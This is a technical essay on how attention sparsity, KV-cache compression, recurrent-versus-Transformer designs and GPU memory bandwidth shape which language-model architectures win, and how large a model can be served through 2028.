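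MiniMax adopted sparse attention in M3, released in June 2026, seven months after explaining its return to full attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. An indexer scores each block by its highest-scoring token, and each group of heads reads 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens, always including the current block. A small change in a score usually leaves the choice of blocks unchanged, so training cannot adjust the indexer through that choice. Instead, the indexer learns to match the attention scores of the main heads.

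Whole blocks suit GPUs better than scattered tokens. During prefill, the program loads one block at a time and gathers all the queries that attend to it. By the paper's estimate, this yields about 85 FLOPs per byte, compared with 16 if the program loaded each query's blocks separately.

Lai and colleagues tested the method on models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and a training budget of 3 trillion tokens. One model used sparse attention for nearly all of its training. Another switched to it after 2.6 trillion tokens, and a third always used full attention.

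| Test | Full attention | Sparse throughout | Sparse after 2.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| Retrieval in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, and the full-attention model scored 72.0. On HELMET, another long-context test, the scores were 45.9 and 46.5, with a larger gap on tasks that required ranking or using retrieved documents. This is much better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because the architecture and training budget were the same. But the results only go up to 128,000 tokens, and the largest savings come at a million.

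At one million tokens, sparse attention takes 28.4 times less arithmetic than full attention. The paper's formula gives this figure if the indexer's vectors are 128 numbers wide, in which case scoring accounts for almost 90 percent of the remaining arithmetic. The indexer must also read a key for every earlier token. In 16-bit format, these keys take an eighth as many bytes as the full keys and values, which would limit the decode speed-up to just under eight times. Lai and colleagues measured speed-ups of 7.6 times for decode and 14.2 times for prefill on an H800.

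Sparse attention does not shrink the cache. By the formula, the test model stores 84 KB per token with either sparse or full attention, or 84 GB at a million tokens. The indexer's keys add about 10 GB at that length. MiniMax charges a higher rate for M3 requests with more than 512,000 input tokens. It kept the million-token limit in M4, its December 2026 flagship, which has 2.74 trillion parameters.

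Designers can also add selection to a trained model without retraining it, as *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) did with two Qwen3.5 models. At 512,000 tokens, prefill became 2.3 to 2.4 times as fast and decode 1.7 to 2.0 times as fast. Scores on MRCR, a retrieval test, stayed close to those of full attention up to 256,000 tokens but were lower at 512,000. Some layers in each model do not use full attention, so the method could not speed them up.

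### DeepSeek-V4's two kinds of compression

DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, reduces both storage and arithmetic by merging neighbouring tokens in the cache. Each merged entry is a vector of 512 numbers that serves every head as both key and value. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of layer, which alternate through most of the model:

- Compressed sparse attention stores one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average over eight tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap, and the weights depend on the tokens' content and position. An indexer then chooses the entries to read, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in the smaller V4-Flash.
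- Heavily compressed attention merges 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens leave only about 8,000 entries, so the heads can read them all without an indexer.

A token must not use a compressed entry that includes later tokens, because the model has not generated those yet. When each entry covers 128 tokens, a token could therefore miss the tokens just before it. To avoid this, every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

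The next table gives the cache for 1,048,576 tokens in 16-bit format, based on vLLM's estimates.

| Layers | Entries per layer | Bytes per entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all 61 | 1,048,576 | 1,408 | 90.1 GB |
| V4-Pro, 30 with 4-fold compression | 262,144 | 1,280 | 10.1 GB |
| V4-Pro, 31 with 128-fold compression | 8,192 | 1,024 | 0.3 GB |

The heavily compressed layers make up half of the model but only 3 percent of its cache. V4 also stores most of each entry in 8 bits and the indexer's keys in 4 bits, which reduces the total cache to about 5 GB. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this is 10 percent of V3.2's cache and about 2 percent of what a common form of grouped-query attention would need. V4-Flash needs 7 percent of V3.2's cache.

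V4-Pro performs 27 percent as many FLOPs per token as V3.2 at this length, although it has more active parameters. DeepSeek's count treats each lower-precision operation as a fraction of a higher-precision one. Much of the reduction comes from the indexer, which has 64 heads of 128 numbers each and takes 16,384 FLOPs to score one entry. Scoring a million separate tokens in 61 layers would take about a trillion FLOPs for each new token. V4-Pro scores a quarter as many entries in half as many layers, which takes about 130 billion FLOPs, and it uses 4-bit arithmetic.

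Merged entries cannot preserve everything about the original tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports V4-Pro's scores on a version of MRCR in which the model has to find the right one of eight similar passages. They stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but fell to 0.59 at a million. The scores don't show how much of the decline comes from compression, since models with full attention also do worse in longer texts. The base version of V4-Flash beat V3.2's on most tests, but DeepSeek had also changed the training data, the optimizer and the connections between layers. No one has published a comparison like MiniMax's, in which only the attention differs.

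### Reasoning and agents

Reasoning models helped make the cache a more pressing problem in 2025 and 2026, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The model must generate each token of those steps in decode and then keep it in the cache. V4's most thorough reasoning mode needs room for at least 384,000 tokens. At 16 bits, a cache of that length would take up about 200 GB with Llama 3.1 405B's design, 27 GB with V3's and less than 4 GB with V4-Pro's.

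Agents also add to the context, because every web page, file or error message that a tool returns becomes part of the text the model must take into account when it processes each later token. In one of MiniMax's demonstrations, M3 made 1,959 tool calls over about 24 hours while improving a GPU program. DeepSeek's agents now retain more of their own reasoning as well. V3.2 discarded earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, while V4 keeps it if the conversation involves tools.

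An agent's request often repeats a long context and adds only a few new lines. If the server has deleted the cache, it has to process the whole context again, so DeepSeek saves caches to disk. A running conversation needs uncompressed entries only for a sliding window of the last 128 tokens, but a future request could resume from any point in the text. Saving the uncompressed entries for every token would take about eight times as much space as all the compressed ones. V4 can instead save the windows only at intervals, or recompute them by reprocessing the most recent tokens, 128 for each layer, or about 7,800 in total for V4-Pro.

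*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, from September 2026, explains that sparse attention had reduced the arithmetic so much that storing and moving caches had become a more prominent bottleneck. The new model needs 890 bytes per token for the part of the cache that covers the whole text, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. At a million tokens, that comes to 0.9 GB. DeepSeek's first language model needed 389 KB per token, 437 times as much as the new model.

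Most of the new saving comes from sharing entries between layers and storing them in 4 bits. Some layers create entries. Others reuse an earlier layer's entries, and some of these also reuse its choice of which entries to read. Each layer still has its own queries and 128-token window. In the second half of the network, the first indexer picks about 16,000 candidates from the whole text, and later indexers search only those. As a result, the arithmetic per generated token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

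V4.1-Flash also reduces the compute needed for prefill, which matters for agents because they read far more than they write. The upper 20 of its 40 layers derive their long-range entries from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can stop there. As a result, the model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill but 16 billion in decode. Only the end of the prompt has to pass through the upper layers, to fill their windows. DeepSeek runs just the last 128 tokens through those layers, which only approximates the windows, and reports a negligible loss of quality. V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Flash overall, but it has nearly twice as many parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the smaller cache.

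## How far hardware decides which designs win

Hardware limits have shaped many details of neural networks, from AlexNet's missing connections to DeepSeek-V4's compressed cache. A stronger claim is that hardware decides which kinds of network succeed at all. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

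The oldest example in the essay is the analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because nobody could make the parts precisely enough, and its main ideas were rediscovered only a century later. Software can also hold back an idea. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned the programming languages LISP or Prolog, which suited systems of logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

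Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out backpropagation, the method for calculating gradients, by the 1960s, and they applied it to deep convolutional networks in 1989. Wide acceptance took about two more decades. Hooker attributes the delay largely to CPUs, which run out of memory bandwidth when they multiply large matrices. GPUs were built for games but happened to be good at this kind of multiplication. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

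AlexNet needed ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs as well as faster chips. In this example, hardware delayed a good idea, which is a weaker claim than saying it made a worse idea win.

### Capsule networks

The capsule network, an image classifier from 2017, may support the stronger claim. Each capsule passes on a small vector or matrix that can describe a feature's position and orientation, rather than the single numbers an ordinary convolutional layer passes on. It also predicts what the capsules in the next layer should contain, and the network gives more weight to predictions that agree. The designers hoped this would help the network handle rotated objects and represent how parts form wholes.

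In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Barham and Isard argue that designs such as capsule networks suffer because fast chips depend on kernels, which are programs carefully tuned for single operations. Engineers tune kernels only for the operations that popular networks use. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but fitted none of the existing GPU kernels.

According to Adrian Colyer's 2019 summary of the paper, the best approach in the two main software frameworks was to assemble capsules from standard operations, which copied and rearranged about 100 times as much data as necessary. Compilers that write new kernels automatically were not yet a good substitute. Even for an ordinary convolution, one compiler reached only an eighth of peak performance after searching for an hour. A compiler beat one hand-written GPU program after about 17 minutes, but a whole network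 needs many kernels.

This is good evidence that unusual designs are harder to try, but it is not evidence that capsule networks would have won on other chips. To win, they would have had to classify images better than convolutional networks for the same number of operations. Hooker admits that it is hard to model how an idea would have done on different hardware.

### Separating hardware from quality

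The lottery argument is easy to apply in hindsight, because every successful network runs well on some chip. It would be weaker in a particular case if the losing design also did worse at equal FLOPs, a comparison that ignores execution speed, or if it still lost after someone wrote efficient software for it. A design that won despite running badly on existing chips would be a counterexample. Mixture-of-experts models come close, since the best design in Sarkar and colleagues' study ran slowly for the amount of arithmetic it did but still had a lower predicted loss than denser ones.

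Comparisons at equal FLOPs also somewhat favor the popular design, because thousands of people have tuned it and few have tuned its rivals.

### Why recurrent networks trained slowly

The best-documented case is the replacement of recurrent networks by Transformers after 2017. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps what it has learned in a state of fixed size. For each token xₜ it computes a new state from the old one:

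hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The most successful recurrent network was the LSTM (long short-term memory) of 1997, which has gates that control how much of the old state to keep. Each new state is a non-linear function of the previous one, so the network has to finish token 499 before it can start on token 500.

During training, the whole text is available from the start, so each layer of a Transformer computes the queries, keys and values of all tokens at once instead of one token after another. A mask stops each token from using later ones.

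In an LSTM layer 4,096 numbers wide, the four matrices that multiply the previous state have 67 million weights, or 134 MB in 16-bit format. If an H100 GPU rereads these weights for every token, it needs at least 82 milliseconds to process a text of 2,048 tokens. Doing the same arithmetic for all the tokens together would take 0.28 milliseconds. A batch of about 295 texts would keep the arithmetic units busy, but the chip would then have to store activations for 600,000 tokens.

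So Transformers could train on far more text in the same time. That is the hardware explanation for their success.

### LSTMs also learned less per FLOP

The rival explanation is that Transformers are better models of language. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same data, with contexts of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a text as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. The LSTM's fixed-size state can explain that pattern, but slow training can't. An LSTM must compress everything it has read into that state, while a Transformer can look up any earlier token.

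Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared how many FLOPs LSTMs and modern Transformers need to reach the same loss. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as many as a Transformer to reach 5.3 nats, and 29 times as many to reach 4.4 nats. The models were tiny, and the LSTMs had a single layer and at most 20.5 million parameters. There is little research on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap, but they seem unlikely to account for the full factor of 29.

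The growing gap also suggests that hardware can affect whether researchers discover a design's advantage. If the advantage appears mainly at large scale, they will find it only if the design runs fast enough to reach that scale. If Transformers had been slow to train, researchers might have missed much of their superiority.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Recurrence is much easier to speed up if the update is linear in the state:

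hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

In the linear update hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ, aₜ and bₜ can depend on the current token but not on the state. Substituting the previous step gives hₜ = aₜaₜ₋₁hₜ₋₂ + (aₜbₜ₋₁ + bₜ), which has the same form and covers two tokens. A program can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, until one step covers the whole sequence. For 2,048 tokens, this takes 11 rounds instead of 2,048 steps. Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, and the large versions of xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, use linear updates that GPUs can process in parallel.

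Without the speed problem, recurrent networks look much more competitive. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models by the same procedure on 100 billion tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and accuracy is averaged over seven language tests.

| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8% |
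| Mamba-3 | 10.35 | 56.4% |
| Mamba-3, multi-input version | 10.24 | 57.6% |

The Transformer was still substantially better at retrieving information from earlier in the text, although no text in these runs was longer than about 2,000 tokens. Lahoti and colleagues expect designers to use recurrent layers mostly in hybrids with some attention.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), a paper from xLSTM's developers, reports an advantage for xLSTM over a much wider range. Across 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, xLSTM had a lower loss than a Transformer with ordinary multi-head attention at every compute budget. The best models of both kinds fell close to a single line relating loss to size, but the recurrent layers took less arithmetic than attention, so the same compute could train a larger xLSTM.

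Linear updates can restrict the problems a network can solve, and *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "dictated by necessity rather than choice". On parity, a simple test where a network must determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a single layer of Mamba-2 did no better than guessing, while non-linear recurrent layers got every answer right. Mamba-3 can solve parity with a linear update because its designers changed the kind of numbers in the state.

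Danieli and colleagues also found a way to train non-linear recurrent networks in parallel. Their program starts with guessed states for all tokens, replaces f with a linear approximation around each guess, and solves the resulting linear recurrence in parallel. It repeats this from the improved guesses, and three rounds were enough. This is close to an ideal test of the lottery argument because it gives the losing design the software it lacked.

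At 7 billion parameters, the new LSTM had a perplexity of 9.16, which was better than a Transformer's 9.55 but worse than Mamba-2's 8.62. The Transformer may have been a weak baseline, because it trailed Mamba-2 by 0.10 nats, whereas the gap in Lahoti and colleagues' smaller runs was less than 0.01. The new LSTM also differed from the original. To keep the computation manageable on the hardware, the group removed the connections between different parts of the state, and it borrowed other components from Mamba.

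### A comparison at 7 billion parameters

The most informative large comparison is *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. It started from Olmo 3 7B, a Transformer with sliding-window attention in three quarters of its layers, and replaced those layers with a version of Gated DeltaNet, keeping the rest of the design and the pretraining recipe nearly the same. The two models trained at about the same speed, so neither had a hardware advantage. The hybrid reached the Transformer's final score on the MMLU knowledge test with 49 percent fewer tokens, and its loss on web text with 35 percent fewer.

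The table gives scores after pretraining and after a further stage of training on selected data.

| Test area | Olmo 3, pretraining | Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, further training | Hybrid, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
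| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The pretraining columns are the fairer comparison because the hybrid's later training used a slightly different data mixture and larger batches. At 64,000 tokens on the RULER retrieval test, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same context-extension method.

The recurrent layers replaced sliding windows, which already leave out distant tokens, so the result is weaker evidence about replacing full attention. Merrill and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to smaller models. By those curves, attention still contributes something, because a purely recurrent network with a billion parameters needs about a fifth more text than the Transformer to reach the same loss.

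Several companies have released large hybrid models, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear. MiniMax returned to full attention for M2 after its earlier hybrid proved worse at complex reasoning, so the advantage hybrids showed at 7 billion parameters may not hold for every design at every size.

The evidence suggests that hardware was only part of the reason the LSTM lost out. The LSTM was slow on GPUs, but it also learned less from each FLOP. Recurrence itself remained viable, and it returned once designers found versions that trained efficiently on the available hardware.

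Hardware continued to shape those versions. According to Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-2 gave up some of the original Mamba's expressive power to train faster. When generating text, such a model performs only about 2.5 FLOPs per byte, far below the H100's break-even of 295. The multi-input version of Mamba-3 uses some of the idle arithmetic capacity by performing up to four times as many FLOPs per update as Mamba-2 on a state of the same size, at similar speed.

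### Depth and width

Designers have more freedom to fit a network's proportions to the hardware. Kaplan and colleagues found that Transformers with the same number of parameters had nearly the same loss over a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 layers, each 4,288 numbers wide, had a loss within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 layers, each 1,600 wide. OpenAI relied on this kind of result when it chose GPT-3's dimensions to suit its GPUs.

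A 3 percent difference in loss is larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as models grow. In the same study, loss was inversely proportional to the 0.076th power of the number of parameters, so a model with an extreme shape can need nearly 50 percent more parameters to make up that difference.

A moderate change to a model's shape can be worth making for speed, even if it raises the loss slightly. Anthony and colleagues found that a well-chosen shape could make a model up to 39 percent faster. Kaplan and colleagues' rule for training compute, with an exponent of 0.05, implies that 39 percent more compute lowers the loss by 1.6 percent. A shape that much faster is therefore worth choosing if it raises the loss by less than 1.6 percent at equal compute. Changing the number of attention heads or rounding up the vocabulary size probably raises it by much less than that.

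Later work suggests that loss depends more on a network's depth and width than it first seemed. For *The Depth Delusion* (2026), Fahim and Karim trained 30 Transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters. One with 64 layers and 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than one with 32 layers and 6.86 billion. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule, the difference in size explains only about a tenth of that gap. The gap is surprisingly large for a doubling of depth, and deeper networks may have needed different training settings. In the fitted trend, when training compute grows 100-fold, the best width grows 4.8-fold and the best depth only 1.7-fold.

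Theory does not settle how far hardware decides which designs win. Designers commonly grow depth and width in proportion, but *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) points out that existing theory gives no reason to think this makes the best use of compute. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also treats depth and width separately, because width limits how much a layer can represent and depth limits how well the network can transform that representation.

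If Fahim and Karim are right, the wide layers that improve quality also suit the hardware, because they give chips larger multiplications and need less traffic between GPUs for each FLOP. Within the flat region, hardware can determine many details of a design without much effect on what the model can do. Designers can pick a number of layers that divides evenly among pipeline stages, or a width that suits Tensor Cores. AlexNet's split was a similar case, since it changed the connections with little or no loss of accuracy.

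### Chips built for the networks in use

Networks also influence chip design. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, and noted that it pays off only if the intended use lasts more than three years. Chip companies therefore design for networks that already have paying users. NVIDIA's H100 has a "Transformer Engine" for 8-bit arithmetic, and in 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only Transformers.

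*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that such specialisation could lock in Transformers at the expense of alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful and recommends that researchers develop algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would also help create a market for it.

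Later chips give some evidence of how well hardware follows research. In 2020 Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to support two ways of compressing networks that GPUs handled badly: storing different weights with different numbers of bits, and deleting individual weights anywhere in the network. Chip makers have since adopted much shorter number formats, down to 4 bits on Rubin, though usually with one format for a whole block of weights. They have made less progress with deleted weights, which speed up the H100 only if they follow a fixed pattern.

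Skipping unneeded work has succeeded mainly where it leaves large, regular pieces of arithmetic, as in mixtures of experts and MiniMax's sparse attention.

Google trained its Gemma 3 models on TPUs and OpenAI trained gpt-oss on NVIDIA GPUs, yet both families mix sliding-window with full attention and share keys and values among groups of heads. Anthropic trains Claude partly on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, but does not publish the model's architecture. The similarity between Gemma 3 and gpt-oss is weak evidence that their shared design won on quality rather than on its fit to the hardware. All three kinds of chip combine large matrix-multiplication units with HBM, so they would favour much the same networks even if a better design existed for some other machine.

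## How fast memory caps the size of a model that can be served

A company can train a larger model by using more chips or more time, but serving it is harder to speed up. The model generates tokens one at a time or in small groups, and each step requires another full pass through the network. A trained model can therefore still be too slow or too expensive to sell.

When a mixture-of-experts model serves many conversations at once, their tokens together use nearly every expert. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 300 tokens use about 99 percent of a layer's 384 selectable experts if routing is even. The time spent reading weights then depends on total parameters, while the amount of arithmetic still depends on active parameters.

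Idle experts add little to the cost of generating a token if they fit in memory and the chips can read them quickly enough. Designers therefore have good reason to keep adding experts until generation becomes too slow.

### One pass through a pipeline of racks

A very large model occupies several scale-up systems, such as servers or racks. The experts in a layer exchange a lot of data, so it is simplest to keep each layer inside one system and connect the systems as a pipeline.

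Suppose half of each system's HBM holds weights and the other half holds KV caches. Let T be the time the chips need to read all of their HBM once. With N systems in the pipeline, the operator divides the conversations into N groups, so that each system always has one group to work on. When a group arrives, the system reads all its weights, which takes T/2, but only that group's caches, which takes T/(2N). A pass through all N systems takes

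N × (T/2 + T/(2N)) = (N + 1)T/2

The limit on this time depends on how fast the text has to appear. If it has to appear at 80 tokens per second, and each pass produces three tokens because the model also guesses ahead, a pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. N + 1 can then be at most 75 milliseconds divided by T.

NVIDIA's GB200 rack has 72 GPUs, each with 192 GB of HBM that it can read at 8 TB/s, so T is 24 milliseconds. That allows N = 2, because a pass through two racks takes 36 milliseconds and a pass through three takes 48. Two racks have 27.6 TB of HBM, half of which can hold about 27 trillion 4-bit weights, or closer to 24 trillion once the scale factors that NVFP4 stores with them are counted.

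The table applies the same rule to other systems. A Rubin GPU takes 13 milliseconds to read all of its memory at the earlier bandwidth figure of 22 TB/s and 15 milliseconds at the current 19.2 TB/s, but the cap is the same at both bandwidths. The Kyber row is based on NVIDIA's plans from before the delays reported in July 2026 and assumes faster memory than the company first announced.

| Scale-up system | GPUs | HBM (TB) | Full read, T (ms) | Longest pipeline | Cap, 4-bit parameters (trillions) |
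|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 | 24 | 2 | 1.3 |
| H200 server | 8 | 1.1 | 29 | 1 | 1.1 |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 13.8 | 24 | 2 | 27 |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 20.7 | 36 | 1 | 20 |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 20.7 | 13–15 | 4 | 83 |
| Kyber rack with Rubin Ultra | 144 | 111 | 13 | 4 | 442 |

Adding racks to the pipeline adds capacity but doesn't make a pass faster, because each conversation goes through the racks one after another. The cap on model size is therefore roughly one system's bandwidth multiplied by the time available for reading weights. A GB200 rack reads 576 TB/s, and reading the caches takes 12 of the 37.5 milliseconds. In the remaining 25.5 milliseconds, the rack can read 14.7 TB, slightly more than the weights in two half-filled racks.

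This also explains why the GB300 rack has a lower cap than the GB200 rack despite having more memory. Both have the same bandwidth, but the calculation fills half of the GB300's larger memory with caches, which take longer to read. An operator could match the GB200's cap by leaving some of the GB300's memory empty.

Three tokens per pass is optimistic. *Nvidia*, an analysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the usual figure at 1.5 to 2, and predicting extra tokens makes DeepSeek-V3's generation 1.8 times as fast. With two tokens per pass, the cap falls to about 14 trillion parameters for GB200 racks and 41 trillion for Rubin. Slower generation raises the cap. At 40 tokens per second instead of 80, a company could use five GB200 racks and serve a model with 69 trillion parameters. These estimates leave out delays in the network and in the arithmetic.

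### The size that training compute favours

The cap matters only if a company would otherwise build a larger model than it allows. If training takes six FLOPs per active parameter per token, and the best model trains on r tokens per active parameter, a training budget of C FLOPs gives a model with √(C/(6r)) active parameters.

Meta's experiments for Llama 3 suggest an r of about 40 for a dense model. Sparse models do best with more training tokens per active parameter, so the estimates below use an r of 120 when one parameter in eight is active and 240 when one in 30 is. They also assume three months of training at 40 percent of peak speed. A 2024 cluster of 32,000 H100s using FP8 would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in that time. With one parameter in eight active, the best model for that much compute would have 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total.

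From 2026 or 2027, the best model would need more than 200 trillion tokens, the supply of distinct training data assumed in these estimates. The shortfall is split evenly between repeating the data and enlarging the model. Model sizes are in trillions of total parameters.

| Year | Training compute (FLOPs) | Serving cap | Best size, 1 in 8 active | Best size, 1 in 30 active | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
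| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.6 | About even at 1 in 8 |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.1–1.3 | 4.2 | 11 | Memory |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 27 | 7.3 | 19 | Training compute |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 20–27 | 10.7 | 30 | Compute at 1 in 8, memory at 1 in 30 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 83 | 30 | 96 | Compute at 1 in 8, memory at 1 in 30 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 442 | 75 | 240 | Training compute |

Memory limited model size most in 2024, when the largest model that companies could serve was less than a third of the best size for their training compute. The 72-GPU racks then raised this cap about twentyfold. By 2028, under NVIDIA's original schedule, even the sparser design would fit easily in memory, and training compute would limit model size instead.

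A model that fits in memory can still be expensive to run. The sparser 2028 model would have 7.9 trillion active parameters, about six times as many as the 2026 model with one weight in eight active. Rubin does 4-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as GB200, but each chip may cost nearly twice as much to run. Processing a prompt token would then cost a little over three times as much as in 2026.

### Known figures and guesses

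The memory sizes and bandwidths of chips already on sale are public, but the compute for most of the training runs is not. The 2023 row is based on rumours that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s. The training figures in later rows are estimates based on known data centres and reported power capacity, and those for 2027 and 2028 are forecasts. Llama 3 405B, whose training Meta described in detail, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, less than a fifth of the figure in the 2024 row.

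Model sizes are just as uncertain. DeepSeek and MiniMax publish theirs, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. Elon Musk said in late 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters. Grok 3 came out in early 2025, before the new racks were common, and by Musk's figure it was more than twice the cap for H100 servers. Companies can evidently exceed the cap if they accept slower or more expensive service.

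The share of active weights affects the result most. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about one weight in 33 for each token, which favours the sparser column. Memory is also the tighter limit in that column in 2026 and 2027. But DeepSeek may have chosen that design because it was short of computing power. With total parameters fixed, using more of them for each token generally gives a better model if the developer has enough computing power to train it. Sparser models also need more text per active parameter, so a shortage of text reduces their advantage.

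The best ratio of text to parameters is also uncertain. Farseer, a scaling formula from 2025, implies that the ratio rises with the training budget, which would make the best models smaller. But Farseer's experiments went up to only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, nearly seven orders of magnitude below the 2028 budget. The effect would also be modest, since doubling the ratio reduces the best size by 29 percent when text is plentiful and by 16 percent when it is scarce. The supply of 200 trillion tokens is a guess too, and companies may have much more data if they count video, images and code from their users.

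Another objection is that a layer's experts don't have to stay within one scale-up system. DeepSeek-V3 can spread them across many servers, so that the GPUs each read a small share of the weights at the same time. This avoids the bandwidth limit, but data must then cross slower links twice in every layer. For V3, those transfers over InfiniBand take at least 15 milliseconds per pass. A model twice as wide with twice as many layers would need about 59 milliseconds, but only 37.5 are available. Spreading experts across servers works for models of V3's size, but it is unlikely to remove the limit for models with tens of trillions of parameters unless links between systems become much faster.

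NVIDIA is also trying faster memory. It licensed technology from the start-up Groq, whose chips keep weights in on-chip memory instead of HBM. In the design that Patel and colleagues describe, GPUs handle attention and the Groq chips run the experts. Each Groq chip holds only 500 MB, so a rack of 256 stores 128 GB. The 10.7-trillion-parameter model in the 2026 row would fill about 42 such racks even at 4 bits per weight. Serving a very large model this way is expensive, though it may be worthwhile for customers who pay extra for speed.

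### The Kyber delay

The 2028 cap depends on Kyber, NVIDIA's planned successor to its 72-GPU racks. Data Center Dynamics reported that NVIDIA originally planned to launch Kyber in the second half of 2027, with 1 TB of memory per Rubin Ultra GPU and 600 kW of power per rack. NVIDIA described the rack as having 576 GPUs, counting each of the four processor dies in a package as a separate GPU. Under its later naming, which counts each package as one GPU, the same rack has 144.

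NVIDIA first announced a memory bandwidth of 4.6 PB/s for the Rubin Ultra rack, about half the figure used to calculate the 442-trillion-parameter cap. At that speed, reading all 144 TB would take 31 milliseconds, which would allow a pipeline of only one rack and cap the model at 144 trillion parameters. The sparser 2028 model, at 240 trillion, would not fit. Training compute is therefore the limit in 2028 only if the rack's memory is much faster than first announced.

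In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA's Kyber rack had slipped by more than a year, to 2028. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* attributes the delay to the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the rack's components and is hard to manufacture. NVIDIA had considered joining two existing racks as a stopgap but dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to the design and the work of operating it. SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra and kept a two-die version with about half the performance, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*.

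NVIDIA denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). A few days later, chief executive Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of the current Rubin systems but did not address the rumours about Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). The current systems do seem to be on schedule. They brought in $20 billion in their first quarter on sale, according to a November report (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That supports the 2027 row but is not evidence about Kyber.

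The year-by-year table assumes that a system becomes common about a year after its release, so a Kyber launch in 2028 would move the 442-trillion cap to 2029. In the meantime, NVIDIA could put two-die Rubin Ultra chips into 72-GPU racks. If each chip has half the memory planned for the four-die version, the cap in 2028 would be about 110 trillion parameters. A 75-trillion-parameter model with one weight in eight active would still fit, but the sparser one would not. Memory would then limit how many experts a designer could add, so the larger training budget would bring less benefit.

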